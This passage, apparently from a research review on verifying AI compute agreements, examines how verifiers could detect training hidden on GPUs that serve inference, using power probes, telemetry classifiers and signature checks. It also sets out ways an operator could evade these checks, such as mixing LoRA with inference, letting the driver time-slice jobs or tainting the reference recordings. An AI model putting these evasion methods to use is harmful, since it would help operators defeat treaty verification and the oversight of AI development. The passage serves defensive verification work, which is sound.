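The disguises cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. An operator with spare chips might accept the slowdown, but would need more time or hardware to do the same amount of training.

#### A separate test for the optimizer dip

The classifier struggled with LoRA mixed with inference because the optimizer updates took up very little of each recording and hardly changed its overall features. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a test that looks for the updates directly. It calculates the strength of the fluctuating current, *e*, for every half millisecond and compares its lowest point with its usual level:

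dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of *e*) / (median of *e*)

The forward and backward passes are fairly even and give a value near 0. Recordings of disguised LoRA typically reached about 0.68. A pause in the work can also cause a deep dip, so the test requires more than half of the signal's strength during the dip to lie below 10 kHz, which was true of updates but not of an idle GPU.

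If the classifier labels a recording as inference but the dip passes both checks, the label changes to training. This test raised detection of disguised LoRA from 48–88% to at least 98%. Detection reached 90–100% even with the classifier trained without disguised examples, so a test based on how training works can partly make up for missing data.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold for dip depth just high enough that none of their recordings of ordinary inference or non-AI workloads would trigger the test. This choice guarantees that the test adds no false alarms on those recordings, so a verifier would have to measure the false-alarm rate again on the service it monitors.

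The inference recordings contain no decode, only forward passes over batches of 512-token sequences, which resemble prefill. Training includes very similar forward passes, so distinguishing it from these recordings is a demanding test. But a chatbot's GPU spends much of its time decoding, and the results don't show how often the classifier would mistake decode, or a changing mixture of decode and prefill, for training.

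### Telemetry or a probe?

The two classifiers have different strengths, and a verifier with access to both signals could use them together.

| | Telemetry | Off-chip probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Depends on the operator's software unless the hardware protects the readings | The verifier owns the sensor but has to protect it from tampering |
| Sampling | Nine readings, once a second | One signal, about 10 million times a second |
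| Time for a verdict | 5–60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Evidence of transfer | Nine GPU models | One H200 |
| Cost | No extra equipment or measurable slowdown | A probe for each GPU, and access to the site |

Telemetry suits a cloud provider watching a tenant better than a treaty inspector, who can't trust the operator's software. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) propose another method for cases where the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU small tasks, such as matrix multiplications, and times how long they take. They should take longer on a busy chip. But on a chip that is serving inference, the declared work also causes delays, and the timing doesn't show whether a second job is training.

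Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, holding out each model in turn. Accuracy on undisguised runs was at least 99.4% for every GPU. Fitting to a variety of GPUs was essential, because classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp tested transfer between language models but not between chips, so a verifier would need new recordings before using their classifier on another chip, such as the B200.

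**Data volume.** A probe also produces much more data than telemetry. At two bytes per sample, 10 million samples a second add up to about 1.7 terabytes a day for each GPU. A slower probe would be enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell by only two percentage points. At that rate, a probe would produce under 7 gigabytes a day for each GPU.

The detection rates don't show which signal is better against disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with an average of 98.2% on unseen disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study, but that figure is the telemetry classifier's overall accuracy. Its average on unseen disguises is 92.2%. The hardest cases in both studies mix LoRA with inference, but they also differ because only Rahman and Tajdari's were designed with knowledge of the classifier.

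### Why these results don't carry over to shared chips

A classifier learns from examples to tell training apart from other work. On a shared chip, it can misclassify hidden training as other work even though the training itself hasn't changed. Kimpson tested a classifier fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings on three shared runs, and it missed one of them completely.

In the earlier illustration, power dropped by 50% when training ran alone and by 15% to 32% when it shared the chip. A test that flagged drops above 40% would detect training when it runs alone but miss all three shared cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's thresholds for dip depth were between 0.32 and 0.47. Their scale measures fluctuations in current rather than watts, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable with these percentages, but another workload that keeps computing during the update should make the dip shallower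 on either scale.

Slower training can also leave a window with no update. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update, and the three longest gradient-accumulation cycles they list took only 1.06 to 1.24 seconds. If a step takes two seconds on an otherwise idle chip and time-slicing gives training a fifth of the time, updates come ten seconds apart, and about half of five-second windows contain none. A verifier checking a shared chip should use longer windows or combine the results of several.

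Sharing a GPU could also raise or lower the false-alarm rate. The 3.1% rate for telemetry applies to the mix of single jobs in that collection, and neither study recorded combinations such as two legitimate services on one GPU or a service running beside a video converter.

With MIG, the verifier could avoid part of the problem by running a classifier on DCGM's readings for each instance, as if the instance were a small GPU. At their fastest, these readings could show a one-second training step without the neighbouring instance's activity mixed in. Neither study used these readings, so this approach would need its own tests, and it wouldn't help if serving and training shared an instance.

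For other sharing modes, the verifier should fit and test the classifier on shared runs. The tests should include honest pairs of jobs and cover different serving loads and shares of training. For example, three sharing modes, four training shares (including none) and three serving loads make 36 combinations. Recording each combination ten times for five seconds would take only half an hour for one pair of models, excluding setup.

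The verifier should then report the detection rate for each combination, since a high average could hide a complete failure at small training shares. Ten recordings per combination are enough to find such failures but not to prove reliability. If the recordings are independent and the classifier detects training in all ten, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74% at the 95% confidence level. The verifier should also test the classifier on combinations it leaves out entirely when fitting, because a hostile operator can choose a load and a training share that the verifier never recorded.

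## Compare the chip with recordings of its declared work

A verifier can also record the chip doing its declared work, then raise an alarm whenever the chip behaves differently. This method, called a signature check, needs no examples of hidden training, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes this method and explains why it should be harder to evade than a classifier. Suppose training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator could fool a classifier that relies on utilization by slowing training to 20%. Training would then take twice as long, which a state might accept. To pass a signature check, the operator would have to make the chip's activity match one particular service while the hidden training runs, not just lower its utilization.

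Kimpson tested a signature check on an off-chip signal, the supply current of one H200, and found no earlier experiment of this kind.

### The procedure

1. Record every kind of work the operator has declared, including idle time, while inspectors confirm what the chip is running.
2. Fit a detector to these recordings alone.
3. Set an alarm threshold using separate recordings of the declared work.
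4. Monitor the chip continuously and give each window a score for how unusual it is.
5. Raise an alarm when 3 of 5 consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The recordings from the first and third steps together form the reference.

In Kimpson's version, a probe sampled the current about 200,000 times a second. A program split the signal into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each window, describing the signal's frequencies and how its strength rises and falls. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current, so the check can detect a change in the signal's pattern but not a simple rise in power.

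The detector is an isolation forest, here a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the recorded windows at a random value of it. A window unlike the rest usually ends up alone after only a few splits. The score is:

score = 2^(−*d* / *c*)

Here *d* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window, and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10 with the program's standard settings. More unusual windows score higher. A window that takes 10 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 7 scores about 0.62.

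Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the 95th percentile of the scores in the separate recordings, so about 5% of those windows score above it. The monitor checks a new window every second, so at a rate like that, it would raise false alarms too often to be useful if one flagged window were enough. Requiring 3 flagged windows out of 5 filters out isolated high scores. An alarm ends after 5 unflagged windows in a row.

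### The co-location experiment

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time, all with the same 168-million-parameter model. Kimpson fitted the detector on just under an hour of recordings from the days before the test day, then set the threshold using two recordings from the day after it, one of decode and one of idle time, which together lasted about half an hour.

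In the co-location runs, serving and training were two separate processes that stayed on the GPU together, and the driver time-sliced them. Kimpson made one run of about 14 minutes for each target training share (25%, 50% and 75%). At 25% and 75%, one process paused between steps to keep the share on target. In the 50% run, which Kimpson calls unthrottled, neither process paused and the driver alone divided the time.

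A second kind of test alternated training and inference in separate time slots. On the test day, training interrupted the declared inference 192 times, for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes each time. Kimpson left out four interruptions that the recordings cut short.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Co-location, all three shares | 100% of windows flagged |
| Four other groups of disguised training | At least 99.9% of windows flagged in each |
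| Time-shared episodes | All 188 detected, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds |
| Declared decode, 0.475 hours | No alarms; 0.6% of windows flagged |
| Declared idle time, 8.35 hours | One alarm; 0.1% of windows flagged |

The median delay is shorter than one window, so windows that still contained mostly serving must already have looked unusual. The median covers only episodes that set off a new alarm. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already active when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected only if the monitor flagged no more than a fifth of the windows without training in that recording.

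The results don't depend much on the exact settings. Kimpson still detected all 188 episodes after setting the threshold anywhere from the 90th to the 99th percentile, or changing the alarm rule to anything from 2 of 3 windows to 5 of 5. False alarms never exceeded two on decode and four on idle time.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for almost 95% of that time. It spent less than half an hour on declared decode, which is too short to establish a low alarm rate. When a monitor raises no alarms in *t* hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*t* per hour at the 95% confidence level. For 0.475 hours, that is 6.3 alarms per hour. A verifier who wanted to show that decode causes less than one false alarm a day would need about 72 hours of decode without an alarm.

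The co-location result also comes from the development recordings, which Kimpson examined before scoring the test day. The detector was never fitted to those runs, but they could have influenced its design. Only the false-alarm rates and the monitor's results on time-shared episodes come from recordings set aside for testing. No co-located training ran on the test day, so the 100% figure comes from three runs of one small model, and the hundreds of windows in those runs aren't independent tests.

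### How thin the margin is

Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68. Windows with co-located training, ordinary training or non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap only because of the first window of each decode run, when serving has just started.

The unthrottled run came closest to passing as declared work. Its lowest window score was 0.658, which is 0.029 above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on only two recordings. When Kimpson resampled them, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, and the highest value would reduce the margin to 0.017.

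The throttled runs may have been easier to detect because their pauses added their own pattern. If so, an operator who started a second process and let the driver divide the time would be harder to catch than one who tried to control the share.

Most of the uncertainty in the threshold comes from idle time. The idle recording alone would give the upper value of 0.641, and decode alone would give the lower value of 0.545. With a threshold of 0.545, the margin would have been 0.113, about four times as large, but the monitor would have flagged idle time much more often.

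The idle recordings may partly reflect a flaw in the equipment. A digitizer that takes 200,000 samples a second records frequencies above 100,000 Hz as false lower frequencies unless a filter removes them first. During training, this effect added at most 0.32% to the variance of the signal. The current of an idle chip varies so little that the false part could be up to 13 times as large as the real one. A filter might make the idle recordings more consistent and allow a lower threshold, but Kimpson didn't test one.

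### Why classifiers fitted elsewhere did worse

Kimpson also fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on the new ones. The first was fitted only to recordings of ordinary training, inference and non-AI work, and the second also to recordings of disguised training. The table shows the share of windows that each classifier labelled as training.

| Recording | Ordinary examples only | Disguised training added |
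|---|---:|---:|
| Co-location, 25% training | 100% | 100% |
| Co-location, 50%, unthrottled | 0% | 100% |
| Co-location, 75% training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

The first classifier misses one of the hidden training runs completely. The second catches all three, but would raise an alarm whenever the service read a long prompt. Its overall false-alarm rate of 16.7% partly conceals this failure, because decode windows outnumbered prefill windows five to one.

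The examples probably explain both errors. The first classifier had learned from examples of training running alone and of inference without decode. In the unthrottled run, the driver kept interrupting training to run decode, which would have broken up the pattern the classifier had learned.

Some of the disguised examples mix a little training into a lot of inference. A classifier fitted to them learns to label some recordings as training even when they consist mostly of forward passes. This helps it catch mixed workloads, but declared prefill also consists of forward passes, and the classifier apparently couldn't distinguish it from a mixed workload.

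Kimpson's probe setup had a lower sampling rate and no filter, which may have contributed. To check, Kimpson made 300 new recordings on the test GPU with the same probe, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design. A classifier fitted to these still detected only 0.6% of the unthrottled run and flagged all of the prefill, so differences in equipment can't be the whole explanation.

A classifier did much better when its training examples included the declared work on the monitored GPU. It detected every co-location window, even though its training included no co-location. It flagged 1.5% of test-day decode windows, compared with 0.6% for the signature check, and raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of decode. On one run of a different disguise, it detected only 76% of windows.

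This classifier's threshold was also fragile. Nearly 99% of the declared windows used to set it scored exactly zero, so the threshold was zero too. Any window identified as AI work would be flagged if one of 500 trees labelled it as training, so a small change in the service could cause many alarms.

Whichever method the verifier chooses, it needs recordings of the declared work on the chip it monitors. The signature check has the advantage of needing only these recordings to fit the detector.

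### How a reference can fail

The check works only if the reference covers all the declared work and nothing else. Kimpson tested what happens when inspectors omit some of that work.

| Work used to fit the detector | Work used to set the threshold | Co-location flagged | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | Active for 99.97% of idle time |
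| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | None on decode or idle time |

In the second row, the inspectors have recorded only decode. The monitor has no recordings of idle time or prefill to compare against, so it raises an alarm almost every time the chip is idle and every time it runs prefill. The verifier can't use such a monitor, but the constant alarms make the mistake obvious.

The third row is more dangerous. The detector again learns only from decode, but half of the recordings that set the threshold are idle windows, which it scores as very unusual. The top 5% of scores therefore all come from idle time, and the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786. No hidden training scored that high, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes and every co-location window. On the test day, it still raised as few alarms as a working monitor.

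The higher threshold also hid that prefill was missing from the reference. With the threshold at 0.569, the monitor flagged every prefill window. At 0.786 it flagged none, so a verifier who checked only whether the declared work caused alarms would have concluded that the reference was complete.

An operator could deliberately cause the same failure to raise an alarm by running hidden training while the inspectors record the declared work. The detector may then learn to treat training as normal, or the alarm threshold may be set too high to catch it. Kimpson showed that both can happen without any increase in false alarms. The verifier therefore needs to control the recording and test the monitor afterwards.

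### Build a reference and check that it works

#### Witness the recording

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code so they can confirm what the chip is running. How much access they would need is an open question. The inspectors might see valuable secrets, so the paper suggests having them live on site with limited contact with home. Some of these secrets could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

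Inspectors could record the GPU while the model answers harmless questions, so the operator wouldn't have to reveal real conversations. The GPU's activity should look much the same whether the subject is sports or cybersecurity. That is plausible, but the numbers a GPU processes can affect its power draw, so the inspectors should test it with several kinds of text.

On a shared chip, the inspectors also have to make sure that no second job is running during the recording. They can restart the machine, run only the declared program and confirm the sharing mode. They also need to check the program's source code, in case it trains a model itself.

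Baker and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier records the declared work on its own trusted hardware. The operator then cannot train during the recording, but a hidden backdoor in the hardware could still distort the result. The recordings must also match the behavior of a different chip, which may be difficult, since Kimpson had trouble matching even a single chip from one day to the next.

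A classifier could in principle screen the recordings for training. But the one that detected all three co-location runs also flagged all declared prefill, so it would also reject recordings that contain no training. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may compare each warhead with a template but first need proof that the template is genuine.

#### Record on several days

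In a side experiment, Kimpson fitted a detector to ten windows from about four minutes of one decode run. It flagged 11% of the windows in the rest of that run and 29% of decode windows from other days. A detector fitted to the full reference, which included decode from several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run. The two detectors used different amounts of reference data and different threshold rules, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a chip's behavior changes somewhat from day to day.

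Idle time varied more. The monitor flagged 0.1% of the idle windows recorded on the test day and 9% of those recorded the day after. The verifier should therefore record idle time as carefully as serving. It should also record several service startups, since the first few seconds look different.

#### Hold back some declared work

The verifier should keep some recordings of every declared workload out of both parts of the reference and use them to measure false alarms. Kimpson couldn't do this for prefill, because the only prefill run was used in the fit. The detector flagged 1 of that run's 170 windows, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat new prefill.

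Refitting the detector with one workload left out at a time is also useful. Prefill and decode put very different loads on the chip, so a detector fitted without prefill should flag it. If it doesn't, the threshold is probably too high.

A simpler precaution is to include in the fit every workload used to set the threshold. The verifier can then calculate a separate threshold for each workload and compare them. With the complete reference, decode alone gave a threshold of 0.545 and idle time alone gave 0.641. With idle time missing from the fit, decode alone gave 0.569, and adding idle time to the recordings that set the threshold raised it to 0.786. A difference that large is a warning, although nobody has established what difference is normal for a commercial service.

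#### Run known training

Even when the declared work causes no alarms, the verifier has to confirm that training would cause them. It can do this directly by running known training on the chip. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows, while the monitor with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17%, a failure that a single test run would have exposed.

However, training that runs alone is too easy a test because it looks very different from serving. Kimpson found that, with a tainted reference, the monitor could miss the unthrottled run completely and still flag almost all ordinary training. So the test runs need to be about as hard to detect as the training the verifier is worried about.

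For a shared chip, the verifier should run known training beside the declared service, in every sharing mode the operator could use and with training taking several different shares of the chip. In at least some runs, the driver or scheduler should divide the time without added pauses. The verifier should record the lowest scores as well as the detection rate, because the rate can be 100% even when the margin is as small as 0.017. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the reference.

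The operator has to agree to these tests, since they interrupt or slow the service. The tests also need to run under normal monitoring conditions. If the operator could change the service or the sharing mode for the test, the result would show only that the monitor works with those changes.

#### Confirm that the declared work took place

A matching signature doesn't prove that the chip did all the work in the operator's log. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might complete the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its physical signature. The operator could then use the saved time for something else. Re-running a sample of the declared work, as in the energy method, helps because it tests the results as well as the signature.

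### What researchers haven't tested

Kimpson's experiment covers one GPU, one small model and one way for two processes to share a chip. As of early December 2026, no newer study appears to have tested a signature check on separate MIG instances, under MPS, or on a large commercial service.

The closest recent work either does not cover GPU sharing or uses simulated data. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several workloads on an L40S with an idle baseline, but in a mode that excludes other jobs. Its results still illustrate why comparing a chip with its normal behavior can be useful. A program that imitated cryptocurrency mining drew a steady 87 watts, about twice the idle level, while the chip's reported utilization stayed at 0%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* sets a threshold on declared work and detects training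 hidden in inference, but in simulated measurements of a whole data center.

#### MPS and MIG

Switching between time-sliced jobs may leave its own pattern in the current. A signature check flags any unfamiliar pattern, so the monitor may have detected the switching as well as the training. Recording two declared inference processes taking turns would have helped separate the two effects, but Kimpson didn't do this.

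MPS and MIG let both jobs run at the same time, so they don't produce this pattern, and the monitor would have to detect the training itself on top of the serving. The margin was thin with time-slicing, and nobody knows whether it would be wider or narrower in these modes.

An honest job sharing the GPU can also change a declared job's telemetry. To detect attacks on GPU programs, *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared them with trusted recordings of the GPU's performance counters. On a scale where 1 means identical, recordings of the image classifier AlexNet running alone had an average similarity of 0.982. The similarity fell to 0.953 when three more copies of AlexNet ran at the same time, and to 0.897 when AlexNet ran alongside a simple program that adds lists of numbers. The system raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row, but the researchers still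 expect more false alarms when programs run together.

MIG instances share the power supply, and Schieffer and colleagues saw training jobs throttle an H100 only when several ran together. A recording made while the other instances are empty may therefore not match the same service on a full chip. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* reports that using the last three of seven slices adds almost no power, so a hidden job that does so could also be hard to detect.

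If several instances run declared services, the probe records all of them together. Each service can be decoding, reading prompts or idle, so two services give 3² = 9 combinations and seven give 3⁷ = 2,187, before counting different levels of traffic. The verifier couldn't record every combination for long. It might be able to use DCGM's per-instance readings instead, but only if it could trust them.

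#### Large models and longer training steps

At two bytes per weight, Kimpson's model takes up about 0.34 gigabytes. An H200 can read that from memory in about 0.07 milliseconds, whereas reading an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 3.3 milliseconds. Decode steps therefore repeat much more slowly with a larger model, and their normal pattern could be closer to that of training or further from it.

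Training steps also take longer with large models. If a step lasts several seconds on its own and the hidden job gets a quarter of the chip's time, some five-second windows may contain only part of a forward pass. Declared prefill also consists of forward passes, so those windows could look normal. Kimpson excluded windows with only part of a step from the detection rates. The quick alarms in the time-shared tests suggest that the monitor can flag partial steps of a small model, but they don't show that it can do so for a large one.

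Kimpson's recordings also leave out LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest case for the earlier classifiers. None of the disguises were adapted to evade the signature check. An operator who knew the detector's features could try to bring the score below the threshold, and the unthrottled run's score would have to fall by only about 5%.

#### Many models and varied traffic

Kimpson recorded decode and prefill separately, while a commercial server usually mixes them. The server may also switch between models, handle one to hundreds of conversations at a time, and receive prompts of very different lengths. The reference has to cover all of this, or normal traffic will cause alarms, but covering a very wide range of behavior gives hidden training more ways to look normal.

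The recording time could also become a burden. Suppose an operator declares 20 models, and the verifier records each at three levels of traffic for prefill, decode and a mixture of the two. At 14 minutes each, the 180 recordings would take 42 hours. Making them on four occasions would take a week of GPU time. The inspectors would also have to return whenever the operator added a new kind of workload. A single detector might learn to recognize intermediate levels of traffic without separate recordings, which would shorten the process, but Kimpson didn't test this.

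A monitor can handle varied work by splitting it into smaller pieces. Almusaddar and colleagues add markers to a program to signal when each kernel starts and ends, so the monitor can choose the right recording for that kernel's settings. On a V100, their system detected an average of 96% of attacks of one type, with false alarms on 9% of normal runs. Very short kernels caused the most false alarms because the counters updated too slowly.

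A verifier could try something similar with the server's request log, comparing each period with recordings of the same model, prompt length and number of conversations. This would keep the range of normal behavior narrow even if the service varied a lot. But the operator supplies the log, so the verifier would have to re-run a sample of the requests to check it.

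## Decide what an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check means the chip's behavior didn't match the recordings of its declared work. The cause could be undeclared work, declared work that has changed since the recordings, or training that the agreement permits. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material. Inspectors have to investigate an anomaly, but the state may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

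A high score on the signature check doesn't make training more likely, because non-AI work scored as high as training in Kimpson's tests. A classifier is more useful for telling the two apart. During 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier fitted on the same GPU raised no alarm. If both raise an alarm, training is the more likely cause. If only the signature check does, the chip may be doing something other than training, although classifiers have also missed training on shared chips.

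### Estimate how many alarms are false

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate.

The true number could be very different, because the estimate is based on a single alarm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 6,300 an hour for the same fleet. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. The decode test was so short that the rate during decode could be as high as 63,000 an hour across the fleet, and the test day included no prefill. Monitoring 100 chips for a day of witnessed declared work would give 2,400 chip-hours, enough to measure the rate to within about 12% if it is near the present estimate.

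#### Longer persistence rules

Kimpson's rule raises an alarm when 3 out of 5 windows are flagged, and the monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day. If flags were independent, the chance of a new alarm at each one-second check would be about 6 × 0.001³, and 10,000 idle chips would raise one false alarm about every five hours. The measured false-alarm rate on idle time is thousands of times higher, so flags must come in clusters, partly because successive windows share four of their five seconds. Requiring a few more flagged windows may help less than it would if flags were independent.

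A rule that combines evidence over hours could help more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses one that works as follows:

1. Start a running score at 1.
2. For each new window, find *p*, the share of training-free windows that look at least as unusual.
3. Multiply the running score by 1 / (2√*p*).
4. Raise an alarm if the score passes 1,000.

A typical window, with *p* = 0.5, multiplies the score by 0.7. A window more unusual than all of 5,000 training-free ones multiplies it by 35, so two of those at the start push the score past 1,000 and raise an alarm. During honest work the multipliers average 1, and the chance that the score ever passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the verifier restarted the score every day, 10,000 chips would raise at most about 10 false alarms a day, compared with 27,000 at Kimpson's rate.

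The guarantee requires the windows to be independent, and they would not be if flags came in clusters. The study also applied the rule to a simulated data center, not to single chips. The score falls during honest work, which delays later alarms. After twelve hours of honest work, scored in five-second windows, even very unusual training would have to run for about 40 minutes to raise an alarm.

#### Sampling chips

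The verifier can also monitor a random sample of chips. If the operator trains on a fraction *f* of the fleet, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If training uses a tenth of the chips, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, with about three false alarms an hour. If training uses 1% of the chips, the verifier needs a sample of 299 for the same chance, with about 34 false alarms an hour. Sampling therefore works best against large runs, which matter most under a compute threshold. The operator must not know which chips are in the sample, so the verifier could put probes on every chip and keep secret which ones it reads.

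#### Agreement between chips

A large training run uses many chips at once, while random false alarms are scattered. If each of the 1,100 false alarms per hour lasts ten seconds, about three chips are in alarm at any moment. Twenty chips would almost never be in alarm together by chance, but a hidden run on 200 chips could put most of them in alarm at once.

Events other than hidden training can also affect many chips at once. A software update may change the current on every chip that receives it. Restarting a service could cause a burst of alarms, because Kimpson's detector flagged the first window of every decode run. Simultaneous alarms on many chips are good evidence of a common cause, which the verifier then has to identify.

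The verifier can investigate long, repeated or simultaneous alarms first, and add short, isolated ones to a running total instead of investigating each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which the operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If all 1,100 alarms per hour were real, and each marked ten seconds of training at half an H100's peak speed, the fleet would still need about 74 days to reach 10^22 operations. The running total may be too low if the monitor catches only part of the hidden work.

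### Investigate in order of what the operator must reveal

Most evidence about an alarm exposes something the operator would rather keep private, so the verifier should start with the evidence it already has and ask for more only if the alarm remains unexplained.

| Step | Question | What the operator reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the probe and the reference | Is the equipment faulty or the reference out of date? | Nothing new |
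| 2. Run a classifier and check facility power | Does the activity look like training? | The site's power use |
| 3. Read the operator's log of changes | Did declared work change, or did permitted training start? | Launch dates, traffic and training schedules |
| 4. Read process and partition records | Did another job start, or did the sharing mode change? | Names and sizes of jobs, perhaps customers |
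| 5. Examine network traffic | Did the chip exchange data as training would? | Timing and volume; contents if the verifier challenges them |
| 6. Witness the disputed work again | Does the operator's explanation reproduce the signal? | Code, to inspectors on site |
| 7. Re-run declared work elsewhere | Did the declared work take place? | Weights and conversations, to a trusted facility |

Suppose 200 chips trigger alarms at two o'clock, and the operator's log shows that a new chatbot model was installed on them at that time. The update could explain the alarms, but the operator could also have used it to hide the start of training. The verifier should witness and record the new model running on one of the chips, then compare that recording with the ones that triggered the alarms. Recordings that match can be added to the reference, and if 30 chips don't match, the verifier continues investigating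 those 30.

**Process and partition records.** The verifier should compare the alarm times with the start and stop times of processes, MPS clients and MIG instances. A process that appears and disappears with the alarm is a strong lead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes requiring chips to keep activity logs, which inspectors would compare with the declared purposes. To protect customers, the operator could replace names with codes and let inspectors see the key only on site. A clean record doesn't rule out training, since one process can both serve and train.

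**Network traffic.** Regular bursts of gradient traffic during the alarm would suggest training. Measuring traffic between chips requires equipment inside the data center, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions of this measurement to need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the links between the data center and the outside world. Devices on those links would calculate a hash of all the data that passes, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. The verifier would keep the hashes and, after an alarm, could demand the original data behind some of them. The operator would therefore have to store any data the verifier might demand. It would send the requested data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it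 to the verifier. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The design is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the data center, but it doesn't directly detect a hidden job whose results stay inside.

The verifier can choose requests that the operator says the chip handled during the alarm and re-run them on a chip that runs nothing else. If the answers match but the current draw doesn't, the declared requests were real and something else probably ran beside them. Re-running them also tightens the bound on how much energy hidden work could have used, but it is the most intrusive step.

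**Facility power.** Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested in simulation whether a power meter on a whole data center could detect training from its repeating steps, even when the steps drift in length. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of windows. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a day of readings still revealed at least 87% of runs. Small training experiments suggested that the operator would need 93–267% more compute to use the disguise. Permitted fine-tuning and other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector, and a normal reading for the whole site doesn't rule out hidden training on an individual chip.

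Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make an operator's refusal of any of these steps a procedural violation in itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further by requiring the operator to power off chips if verification can't give enough assurance about them. Inspectors or other approved methods then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

### Permitted training on serving chips

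Honest operators have a reason to mix inference and training when they do reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating attempts and updating the model's weights. They can switch the same GPUs between the two tasks, give each task its own pool of GPUs, or run both on every GPU at the same time.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements on a model with 397 billion parameters. It used 64 GPUs for the shared pool, and 64 for training plus another 32 for generation in the separate pools.

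| Change with separate pools | |
|---|---:|
| Total time per step | −13.1% |
| Generation time | −32.3% |
| Training time | +0.4% |
| GPUs used | +50% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that separate pools greatly improve throughput at little extra cost. But using 96 GPUs for 87% of the time takes about 30% more GPU time per step, so an operator short of chips could reasonably choose to share GPUs instead.

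Other results depend on scale. On one task in *Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs* (2026), which used Google's AI chips, separate pools took 1.61 times as long per step with 8 chips but 0.90 times as long with 128. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a large run that used separate pools for about five days, with 256 H200s for training and another 256 for generation.

The third arrangement is the hardest for a verifier. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) runs a training process beside a generation process on every GPU under MPS. On H100s, tensor activity rose from 10% with generation alone to 51% with both. CTRL was 1.10 to 1.26 times as fast as alternating the two processes on the same GPUs, and up to 1.41 times as fast as the best split of the GPUs into separate pools. Training hidden beside a chatbot would share the GPU in the same way. Some chat services also fine-tune while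 they serve, as BubbleTea does.

#### What a declaration should contain

A declaration that covers such work should state that training is allowed and name the chips, the sharing mode, the model, the schedule, and the number of updates and tokens. Stating the share of time spent on training isn't enough, because it can understate training's share of the arithmetic. In one workload that Yang and colleagues measured with alternating phases, a 14-billion-parameter model spent 52% of each step on generation and 42% on scoring and updates. Generation takes about 2 operations per weight and token, while scoring and updates take about 8, because they include a forward pass through a reference model as well as training. Scoring and updates therefore accounted for about four fifths of the arithmetic in less than half of the time.

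The verifier can also use the counts to compare the run with a threshold. Each step covered about 452,000 tokens, so scoring and updates took about 8 × 14 billion × 452,000, or 5 × 10^16, operations per step. The run would need about 200,000 steps to reach 10^22 operations.

#### What the verifier loses

If the declared work includes training, the reference has to include it too, which makes the signature check much weaker. Kimpson added recordings of ordinary training to those the detector learns from. When they made up 7% of the total, the detector no longer flagged any of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run. At 60%, it typically missed the unthrottled co-location run completely. The alarm threshold was even more sensitive to added training, and adding 18 training windows to the 340 used to set it was enough to hide the unthrottled run.

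The verifier therefore cannot treat training on a mixed chip as a sign of cheating. It has to find out whether the operator trained more than declared or trained a different model, and power readings are poor evidence of either.

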